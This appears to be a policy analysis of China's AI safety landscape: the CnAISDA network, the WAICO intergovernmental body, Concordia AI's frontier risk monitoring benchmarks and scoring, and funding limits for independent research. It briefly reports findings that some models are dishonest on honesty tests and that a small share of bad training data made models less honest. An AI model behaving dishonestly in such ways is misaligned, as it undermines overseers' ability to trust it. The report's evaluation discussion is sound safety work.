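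Xi used the phrase almost five years after Xue's committee of professors did. The committee probably had some influence, since it was part of the government's own advisory system and the wording barely changed. But Xi's speechwriters may have taken the phrase from elsewhere, because the idea is common abroad and Fu Ying had already led work in 2019 on a set of principles that included keeping AI controllable.

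The phrase was also taken up more in speeches than in law. The 2021 norms were not binding. Singer and colleagues point out that the binding rules for generative AI issued two years later required a safety assessment mainly about politically sensitive content.

The model AI laws, complete drafts written by two teams of scholars, have done worse. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law, which encouraged the scholars to think their clauses might soon be useful. The 2025 plan dropped it, and the government continued with separate rules and standards.

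It is hard to say how often this happens. Geopolitechs' doubts about academic influence are one observer's impression. Failed model laws are public, but experts give much of their advice in private, so outsiders would struggle to count the times a professor talked a ministry out of a bad idea.

Xiao describes a related "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. The people who understand frontier risks best work in companies, universities and safety groups, while governments hold the power to act on those risks. She proposes bringing more expertise into government and creating regular channels between officials and technical experts. CnAISDA is supposed to be one of those channels, although its founders designed it mostly to engage with foreigners.

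### Why a network and not an agency

Britain and the United States each created a new institute inside government. China instead grouped eight existing bodies under a new name:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry;
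- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, think the government wanted to avoid choosing one group over the others. By late 2024, several groups seemed to be bidding to become China's AI safety institute. New institutes had opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites had appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Choosing one would have annoyed the others and the cities and ministries behind them. With a network, the government could give all the strongest candidates a share.

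Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events at the Paris summit, gives a less flattering explanation. In its account, the research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety, and the government either had not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. The two explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has a good reason not to choose one institution to lead.

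China could also choose a network without looking less serious than other countries, because Canada, France and India had all divided the work among existing organisations by early 2025. A network was cheap and took no powers away from the CAC or the industry ministry, whereas a new agency with the right to test models would have had to take over some of those powers.

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the change in order may be deliberate, to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. They may be partly right, but the organisers were not consistent even in English. The Tsinghua institute's English report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph.

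### Who is in it

CnAISDA has eight members but is concentrated at Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number. Elmgren and colleagues name seven leading figures: Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT, and Xu Wei, who led the Tsinghua study of agents in simulated emergencies. Five of the seven, counting Zhou, have posts at Tsinghua.

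Yao, the best-known scientist among them, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has publicly warned that AI could eliminate humanity. He heads Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, whose undergraduate "Yao Class" has produced founders of several leading AI start-ups.

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute bears Yao's Chinese given name, Qizhi (期智). He founded it in 2020 with support from the city. It gives his Tsinghua circle a base in Shanghai, and some of its researchers worked on Xu's study of agents. It also helped organise the launch of CnAISDA. Because CnAISDA claims to represent the whole country, it benefits from having a second member in Shanghai, but Qi Zhi and Tsinghua are hardly independent of each other.

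CCID differs from the other members. It does research and technical work for the industry ministry, helps coordinate more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and provides testing services for the military industry. Before joining, it had played little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues guess that it joined to provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or to represent the "development" half of the association's name.

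### How the advocates got their institute

The idea came from abroad. Chinese experts attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Some of these experts had already signed international statements on the risk of extinction from AI, and they now had a model to copy. They gained a practical reason to copy it in May 2024, when a group of countries agreed in Seoul to link their safety institutes in a network that did not include China.

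In June 2024, at BAAI's annual conference, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm. A month later the Party's Central Committee called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system" in its five-year programme of reforms. The Committee placed the call next to passages on pandemics and cybersecurity and didn't specify which AI risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A senior official in Jiangsu province read more into it, and called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology". The vagueness helped the institute's advocates present it as a way to carry out a decision the Party had already made.

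In a September speech at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", almost five months before its public launch. In November the international network of institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco, with ten members. DigiChina reports that some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China had no formal membership. It isn't clear whether the organisers kept China out, or whether Chinese officials had held back from announcing an institute for fear of then not being invited. Either way, the lack of an institute made it easier to leave China out.

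Officials could therefore accept the advocates' case without sharing their fears. A Chinese institute would get the country into meetings where others were discussing how to test advanced models, and it would place no new duties on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to join global discussions. The argument was politically shrewd, but a body approved to represent China in such discussions has no obvious right to inspect anything.

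Fu has said that the association has government support, but at first nobody outside knew which part of the government she meant. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. By October 2025, an official from the commission had publicly confirmed that the state backed CnAISDA, though the formal relationship remained unclear.

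### Paris, February 2025

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Tsinghua institute's account, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), reports more than 60 experts, over 150 on-site registrations and an online audience of more than 140,000. Xue introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the country in talks with other AI safety institutes.

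China joined the group at an awkward time, just as some of its founders were losing interest. Geopolitechs found that many Chinese visitors thought the summit had shifted from safety towards innovation. JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

CnAISDA's founding document is more ambitious than the association's structure. It contains six proposals, ranging from cooperation against terrorist use of AI to helping developing countries with safety testing. The United Nations would be the central platform, and the safety institutes would compare common risks and share good practice.

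In the English version, CnAISDA asks scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten human survival. The Chinese version is weaker because it calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which would require a number or at least a test. Foreign analysts have quoted the English phrase as a sign of how seriously CnAISDA takes catastrophic risk, but they should probably discount it a little.

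CnAISDA also proposes that the international community be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which fits badly with Chinese companies' practice of publishing model weights. The Chinese text uses the word "distribution" (分发), and publishing a model's weights is a way of distributing it. Yet in an article about the launch, Fu defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes it easier to find problems. That argument is reasonable for ordinary faults, but it doesn't answer CnAISDA's concern about the distribution of dangerous models.

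### Two summers in Shanghai

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, CnAISDA held several well-attended panels, including one titled "The Harmonious Future of AI and Humanity". The discussions also covered harder subjects, including technical verification (ways to check that a country or company is keeping an agreement on AI) and systemic risks from AI agents. Elmgren and colleagues thought many in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time. CnAISDA also lent its name to the expanded company safety commitments CAICT had prepared.

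A year later, on the evening of 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a quieter event, a closed-door workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people. According to the Tsinghua institute's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the participants included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and other countries, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Three Tsinghua research bodies hosted the workshop with the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. The academy belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group, so it probably has more expertise in presenting China to the world than in testing models.

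The programme was fairly technical, however. Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people who rely on AI get worse at thinking for themselves. He also presented his team's work on automating safety tests. Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Maturity models, common in software engineering, grade how well developed an organisation's procedures are, not how dangerous its products are.

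The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. Mutual recognition would help a company sell a model abroad without repeating every test. They also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, which suggests that this was still unsettled seventeen months after the launch.

### Compared with London and Washington

| | CnAISDA | Britain's AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
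|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of eight institutions | Part of a government department | Part of NIST, the standards agency |
| Staff | None of its own (October 2025) | More than 100 full-time (June 2025) | Government staff |
| Budget | None of its own (October 2025) | £50 million a year when it was set up | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| Testing | None in its own name | Tests frontier models | Tests frontier models |
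| Access before release | None reported | Voluntary arrangements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |

The British and American figures are one to two years old, so either institute may have changed size since, but the difference from CnAISDA is so large that this hardly matters. In October 2025 CnAISDA had no website in Chinese, which suggests that its organisers hardly expected Chinese developers to consult it.

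Authority over testing is a more important difference than money. Nothing public suggests that CnAISDA can tell its members what to test, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT can run serious tests and the members together have far more researchers than the British institute. The laboratory publishes its results under its own name, and CAICT issues its own certificates. If two members reached opposite conclusions about a model, the association would have no procedure for deciding between them.

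The Western institutes began without a legal right to see a company's model before release and have relied on developers to cooperate. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and Geopolitechs notes that the two governments' institutes have jointly tested models from both companies. Companies can benefit from cooperating, for example by getting expert advice on dangers that involve classified knowledge. CnAISDA has no testers of its own to offer in exchange.

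CnAISDA also has no known part in the CAC's registration of chatbots. The CAC therefore holds legal power over models, while CnAISDA represents China in international discussions of frontier safety. A foreign institute that reaches an understanding with CnAISDA about testing can't assume that the CAC will apply it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that a new intergovernmental body, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed that July, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad. That body is now the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

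The founding agreement, which the first 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026, commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. The next day, he told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

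A council of members will make WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities: helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but testing frontier models is not among the priorities.

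WAICO had 38 founding members by November. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it. He promised to get WAICO running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (Yicai, 2026). Russia then accepted the agreement by government decree. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the decree, so this may mean only that Russia's acceptance took effect that day.

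WAICO also held a first meeting in Beijing in November, according to the *Tehran Times* article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The Iranian delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and complained about sanctions and the military use of AI. An ethics department could take up frontier safety, and the council can set up working groups. But if this meeting is a guide, members will want to discuss access to chips and American power before deceptive models.

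WAICO's membership is the strongest evidence against the prediction. SESEC lists 37 members, none of which belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Of the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, only Kenya is on the list. WAICO can't replace CnAISDA as China's contact with the British, Japanese or Singaporean institutes because their governments are not members. An organisation with dozens of members also can't formally represent just one of them. SESEC compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-linked group of mostly richer countries, which is a better comparison than a testing institute.

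At the workshop two days after the signing, the organisers still described CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with safety institutes around the world, which also suggests that it was not about to disappear.

Geopolitechs was closer to the truth about political attention. Xi announced WAICO, the foreign minister signed the agreement for China and the legislature ratified it. WAICO will have a permanent headquarters in Shanghai, while CnAISDA uses a university's telephone number. It seems too early to dismiss WAICO as a show, though The Business Times' *Waico* (2026) reports that Western observers tend to do so. SESEC cites an estimate that WAICO's members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Many of these countries have few AI rules of their own and may well adopt the standards of whoever trains their officials.

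The official dialogue between China and the United States may be a more serious competitor to CnAISDA. If the two governments discuss dangerous models directly, they will have less need for an association whose status neither side can clearly define. Xiao's article proposes a joint technical working group beneath the official talks, which could allow both the dialogue and CnAISDA to continue. CnAISDA's members are obvious candidates for the Chinese half of the group.

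### Beyond convening

CnAISDA has done little besides hold meetings, produce its founding document and put its name on the company commitments. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that it had taken little substantive action on global risks, and the 2026 workshop gives no strong reason to change that judgement.

CnAISDA's supporters could point to influence at home. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA may have helped shape this. Even if they did, the association probably deserves little of the credit. The Party had already asked for a supervision system in July 2024, before CnAISDA existed, and Xue, Yao and Fu had their own access to senior officials long before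 they formed the association.

CnAISDA has some value as a convener. Before 2025, a foreign institute that wanted to discuss frontier testing with China had to guess which of half a dozen organisations to approach, and each could speak only for itself. CnAISDA gives foreigners a single state-approved point of contact. It also gives Chinese scientists some political cover for meetings that might otherwise look suspicious. Xiao says researchers worry that such exchanges could harm their careers or freedom to travel.

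The most useful next step would be a joint test with a foreign institute, with the methods and results published under CnAISDA's name. Singapore is the most likely partner, since it has already worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses. CnAISDA's members already have the engineers, so it wouldn't need a large budget, but it would need its members to agree on one method and permission to publish a bad result about a Chinese company.

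## Concordia AI and its monitoring of frontier models

Concordia AI, a private organisation, has run a platform since late 2025 that scores Chinese and foreign models for catastrophic risk. It already publishes unfavourable results about Chinese companies, although it has much less official standing than any member of CnAISDA.

### Who runs it and who pays

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. Its Chinese name is 安远AI, and the first character is the "an" of anquan ("safety" or "security"). It calls itself a social enterprise, an organization that pursues a public purpose and may earn money. Chinese national law has no legal form of that name, so the label doesn't show whether the Beijing office is a company or a charity. The difference matters because registered charities must disclose their finances and accept government supervision, as ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety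 Money Problem* explains.

Concordia AI's funding is also hard to trace from outside, as is funding across the field. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that general donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent researchers. The sources matter because fees from Chinese developers would give Concordia AI a reason to assess them leniently, while a large foreign donor could make Chinese officials suspicious.

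### Reports, briefings and a forum

Concordia AI published its first report on AI safety in China in October 2023, and Tse handed it to other participants at Britain's summit the following month. Staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute, according to the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website.

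The second edition took its definition of frontier AI from the British summit, and left out military weapons and most work on protecting AI systems from attack. These limits are reasonable for a report on frontier safety, but foreign readers therefore see the part of Chinese anquan that most resembles their own concerns. Those who read nothing else could easily overestimate how much of the Chinese effort goes into that part.

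Concordia AI is fairly strict about which groups it counts as key research groups. It listed 13 in 2023, then applied a higher standard in the second edition. It dropped five that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, which left 11. If it only wanted to advertise the field, it would probably have kept the lower standard and announced a longer list. Its monthly count of papers has kept rising, from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes.

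The newsletter is more useful for following events. In September and October 2026 its regular issues appeared about every two weeks, and Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote most of them. Many items have one paragraph of background and another on implications, so a reader can accept the facts and still question the interpretation.

Concordia AI advises developers mainly through the risk framework it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It meets officials at the forum it holds during the Shanghai conference. Concordia AI reports that a deputy secretary-general of the city government opened the 2024 forum and said Shanghai would explore ways to test large models. The speakers that year included CAICT's Wei Kai and the president of the Carnegie Endowment. By 2026 the event was called the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, and its speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan.

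Tse chaired the 2024 discussion of safety testing. The participants agreed that existing methods were insufficient and ad hoc, and Wei argued that outside testers provide a public good because they lower the cost of safety for the whole industry. Concordia AI launched its own testing platform about sixteen months later.

### What the platform measures

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI left out persuasion and collusion, which the Shanghai laboratory had tested, but put biological and chemical risks in separate categories.

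For each kind of risk, Concordia AI uses benchmarks that other researchers have published, some of which measure what a model can do. The table gives the main results from the first edition, which covers the third quarter of 2025, as *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports them.

| Capability test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer questions about cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
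| CyberSecEval 2 (exploitation) | Exploit software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Solve tasks from hacking contests | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Find mistakes in laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench (cloning) | Work out steps in cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench (sequences) | Interpret DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
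| WMDP-Chem | Answer questions relevant to chemical weapons | Scores rose slightly |

The other benchmarks measure safeguards and honesty.

| Safety test | What it measures | Good results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
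| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Two in five models refuse most harmful questions on one of the two biology tests, but fewer than one in six do on the other, possibly because its questions are harder to recognise as harmful. A model's safety score therefore depends a good deal on which tests are included and how much weight each gets.

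None of these tests measures how much a model would help a real attacker. At the 2024 forum, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum had urged testers to compare what people can do with a model with what they can do using, for example, a web search. That comparison requires experiments with human volunteers, which are slow and expensive, and Concordia AI would have to repeat them for every new model. Benchmarks are a sensible choice for a small organisation that wants to publish regular updates, as long as readers treat the scores as warning signs.

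Loss of control is the hardest risk to measure this way. *10 Key Insights* describes only one test for it, MASK, which measures honesty. Concordia AI calls honesty a proxy and an early warning. A dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or intentions. But a model can lie to please its user without any tendency to resist control, and a model that answers honestly in a test may still do damage if given tools and a badly chosen goal.

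### From two scores to one index

Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and combines them into a Risk Index that rises with capability and falls with safety. *10 Key Insights* does not give the equation, and the choice of equation greatly affects the results.

Two simple rules show why. Let C be the capability score and S the safety score, both out of 100. The first rule multiplies capability by the gap in safety:

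R = C × (1 − S/100)

The second takes the average of capability and the gap:

R = (C + 100 − S) / 2

Neither is necessarily the rule that Concordia AI uses. The table applies both to three invented models.

| Invented model | C | S | Index by multiplication | Index by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, first model | 50 | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Careless developer | 50 | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| Careful developer, next model | 75 | 80 | 15 | 47.5 |

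For the first model, multiplication gives 50 × 0.1 = 5. The careful developer's next model is 50 percent more capable and ten points less safe. Multiplication triples the index, from 5 to 15, while averaging raises it by only 58 percent. Which of the three models is the most dangerous also depends on the rule.

Multiplication makes more sense than averaging, because a model that can't do anything dangerous gets an index of zero however badly it behaves. Averaging would give such a model an index of 50 if it had no safeguards. But multiplication is very sensitive when safety scores are high, so a small fall in safety from 95 to 90 doubles the index.

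For an open-weight model, either index describes only the version that the developer released, not the copies that other people have retrained.

### Results for 2025

In the year up to the first edition, the highest Risk Index rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control.

These figures follow what Concordia AI calls the cumulative maximum, the highest index that any model has reached so far. It can never fall, and it would stay flat if every new model were safer than the record holder. It shows when the worst available model got worse, which matters because criminals can choose the model they use. It is a poor guide to the typical model, and the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk in the same year.

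Concordia AI also found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. It supports this with a comparison that doesn't use the index's equation. A model is on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. In the invented example, the careful developer's first model is off the frontier because its successor scores higher on capability and lower on safety. The other two models are on it. Most of the real models on the frontier were reasoning models. I think this result is more robust than the percentages, although it still depends on the choice of benchmarks.

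Open-weight and closed models scored about the same on both capability and safety, though the most capable models were mostly closed. The exception was biology, where open-weight models scored "notably lower". *10 Key Insights* does not specify whether this refers to capability, safety or both. Lower capability would be reassuring, but lower safety would be worrying because anyone can download these models.

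### Two updates in 2026

The report for the first quarter of 2026 came out on 29 May. According to the archive of Concordia AI's newsletter, the report's headline finding was that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

This is plausible, because developers know how to teach refusals. They collect dangerous requests, write good answers to them and train the model on the pairs. Chinese companies also have practice at this, since a chatbot must refuse enough forbidden questions to pass registration. Nobody has an equally dependable method for teaching honesty, and a small share of bad training data made models less honest in the Shanghai laboratory's experiments. The improvement in refusals also matters less in China than in the United States, because so many Chinese models are open-weight.

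Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. On 12 August, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In the first edition, the largest rise over a year was 50 percent.

Some of the increase is probably real, because Chinese and American models became much better at hacking during 2026. But a new version of a platform usually brings new tests or scoring, and either can change an index substantially. Harder safety tests would lower every model's safety score, and under a multiplying rule that alone could double or triple the index of an unchanged model.

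A tester could separate the two causes by scoring the 2025 models again with the 2026 method. The method would explain most of the rise if the old models' indices also tripled, and the new models would explain most of it if those indices stayed the same. Without that comparison, the severalfold rise in the index doesn't show that the danger itself has multiplied by the same amount.

Threshold crossings need similarly careful interpretation. If testers set the threshold at a fixed index score, models can cross it because the scoring changed. A crossing is much stronger evidence when the threshold marks a specific ability, such as beating experts at a dangerous task.

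### Chinese and American models

The results do not divide neatly by country. The first edition found the following patterns in the main model families:

- GPT and Claude, both American, had stable low risk in all four areas.
- DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, all Chinese, rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry.
- Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply in loss of control.
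- Hunyuan, from Tencent, rose steeply in biology.

Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore ahead of the Chinese developers on safeguards, but xAI was not. The Shanghai laboratory's later test with malicious code gave a similar ranking.

The Chinese indices fell even though DeepSeek and Alibaba were releasing more capable models that year, which suggests that the companies' safeguards improved faster than their models' capabilities. Concordia AI's finding about Tencent may have influenced the company's later biology tests of Hy4, but Tencent had other reasons to run them, including pressure from regulators and foreign customers.

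### Official tolerance and foreign trust

Concordia AI needs both the Chinese government's acceptance and credibility abroad to do its work. Its forum is part of a government-run conference, and its developer partners include a state-backed laboratory. Few people abroad would read its reports if they thought it spoke for the government.

So far it has kept both. Tse served on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities for AI safety, with Bengio, Xue and Zhou. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists his colleague Kwan Yee Ng as a contributor. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that OpenAI received a delegation at its headquarters in October. These invitations show that people on both sides find Concordia AI useful and competent. They are weaker evidence of its independence,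 because a skilled intermediary could get the same invitations by never saying anything its hosts dislike.

Much of what Concordia AI publishes is blunt. After the 2025 conference, *AI Safety in China* pointed out that the revised company commitments no longer mentioned agents or robots, and called the companies' disclosures "relatively generic". It counted 16 forums on safety and governance at the conference, up from 15 the year before, and concluded that attention to these topics had stayed about the same. That November, it judged that political interest in frontier risk appeared limited at the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC. Concordia AI also noted that TC260's emergency guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly. The monitoring platform also gives poor scores to named Chinese companies.

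However, all of these criticisms concern an official document or a company doing too little about frontier risk. Chinese officials can accept that complaint, since Xi himself has called for AI to stay under human control. They would find a sustained attack on the censorship rules much harder to tolerate. By focusing on frontier safety, Concordia AI avoids most of that conflict. This is sensible for an organisation that wants to survive in Beijing, but its bluntness about frontier safety does not show how freely it could speak on other subjects.

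Concordia AI also reports on events in which it takes part. Its newsletter's issue on the 2025 conference covered the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework, which Concordia AI had helped to write, and the test report, to which its technical staff had contributed. The issue also described a statement by experts, including Tse, as a sign of "growing consensus". The newsletter disclosed the connection each time, so careful readers can allow for it. But Concordia AI can't serve as an outside check on the Shanghai laboratory's framework, and their agreement about which risks matter is not independent confirmation.

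The newsletter's interpretation is sometimes more hopeful than the evidence supports. When Geoffrey Hinton met Chinese officials in 2025, the published summaries did not say which safety risks they had discussed. The newsletter suggested he had probably raised loss of control, because he had often talked about it in public. This was a fair guess and was labelled as one, but it may be presented as fact as other authors repeat it.

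The platform's raw scores require less trust in Concordia, because other researchers created the benchmarks and anybody can run them on a downloaded copy of DeepSeek or Qwen and compare the results. Bias could enter more easily through the choice of tests, the weights, the equation and the thresholds. A drawback of public tests is that developers can train their models on similar questions.

The newsletter's selection of news is harder to check, but Concordia AI also publishes in Chinese on WeChat, so a bilingual reader could compare what it tells each audience about the same event.

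## Money, careers and grassroots groups

China has very few organisations like Concordia AI, although it has plenty of people rich enough to fund more. In the United States and Britain, a few wealthy donors kept AI safety research going while almost everyone else ignored it, but no donor is known to have done this in China. Nick Corvino, who lived in Beijing and wrote about the problem for ChinaTalk in October 2026, thinks independent Chinese AI safety has "basically no money". This is an informed impression, since nobody publishes how much independent groups receive.

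### What Chinese donors give

The table uses figures that ChinaTalk collected. The donations are for 2023.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 539, worth $2.2 trillion | 989, worth $8.4 trillion |
| Charitable donations | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |

American billionaires hold nearly four times as much wealth as Chinese ones, but Americans give about 27 times as much. The real difference in giving may be somewhat smaller, because the Chinese total, according to EconoTimes, covers gifts to social organisations and Red Cross bodies and so may miss some direct gifts to public universities and hospitals.

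The type of donor also matters, because a company that depends on officials' goodwill has good reason to fund a school or a hospital, whereas a rich individual can fund an idea that most people find strange. Western AI safety has relied on such individuals. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give AI safety $250–600 million a year, and expects well over $1 billion in 2027 as AI companies go public. Chen (2026) writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, but also asks how badly a crash in AI shares would hurt safety funding.

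Chinese donors favour established causes. Health received 37 percent of donations in 2023, education 25 percent, and scientific research just under 10 percent. Research donations came to 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion), at least three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all Western AI safety philanthropy. The figures don't show how much of the research money went to AI safety.

Many people also distrust charities. In 2011 a young woman named Guo Meimei, who claimed a connection with the Red Cross, showed off luxury cars and handbags online, and the scandal badly damaged confidence in large charities. Corvino still heard people cite corruption as a reason not to donate.

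### The rules on charities and foreign money

China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register and accept government supervision. Article 4 places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk treats this clause as part of the original law, but EconoTimes traces it to a 2023 amendment. Registration is free, but it usually takes more than 90 days and requires a fairly large amount of registered capital, according to Indiana University's *Country Overview*. A small group of graduates without a funder would struggle to raise that capital.

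None of this is specific to AI safety. A donor who pays for a professor's experiments on deceptive models is supporting scientific research, which officials already regard as useful. They would view a campaign to slow down AI development differently. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution found no interest in political activism among Chinese nonprofits, most of which provide services that address a widely recognised social problem.

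The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, probably matters more for AI safety. Suppose a foundation in California wants to give $200,000 to three engineers in Beijing who test models for dangerous abilities. It has two legal routes:

- It can open a representative office. It first needs a Chinese authority to sponsor it, and then it must register with the provincial police. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the evolving foreign NGO regulatory landscape in China* (2026) explains that sponsors are hard to find, partly because their duties are unclear and they worry about liability.
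- It can file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. The money must then pass through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts.

A foundation that uses neither route can't finance work in China. Even a foundation that uses one of them may not fund political or for-profit activity, so the engineers couldn't take the grant as a start-up that sells its tests.

Groups that register as nonprofits and find a legal route to foreign funding still face risks. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law reports that Chinese groups often need approval for foreign donations, and that the authorities closely monitor and sometimes harass groups that accept them. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese nonprofits received 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad before the law. Within a few years, they received the same share from domestic sources.

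Public universities are in a better position because they, like public research institutes, frequently receive foreign grants, according to the Council on Foundations' *Nonprofit Law in China* (2026). The Californian foundation would therefore probably do better to fund a professor, who could hire the three engineers. The research might be just as good, but the engineers would work for a university, and their work would depend on its priorities.

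### State and company money

The state could easily replace the missing donors. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, in eighteen months it has launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. There appears to be no public figure for state spending on AI safety. ChinaTalk points out that safety is not the main job of any of the large state-backed bodies working on it, so it competes with their other work for money. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and a new safety platform called Shu'an, but it also builds models.

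Local governments pay for safety when it helps local industry. In June 2026 the Longgang district of Shenzhen opened a centre that tests AI systems and robots for local companies (Longgang Media Convergence Group, *Longgang opens 2 hubs to secure AI, robotics Industry*, 2026). Such a centre can help a robot maker find faults before its customers do, but it has little reason to study how a future model might deceive its developers.

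Some companies, including ByteDance, have begun to spend more. Inferential Gap's *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* describes a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by Z.ai. If that means US dollars spent within a few years, it would be comparable to everything Western donors give to AI safety, so the figure needs confirmation. Employers also decide which results from company-funded research to publish, a condition that a grant to an outsider need not have.

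### Safety as a business

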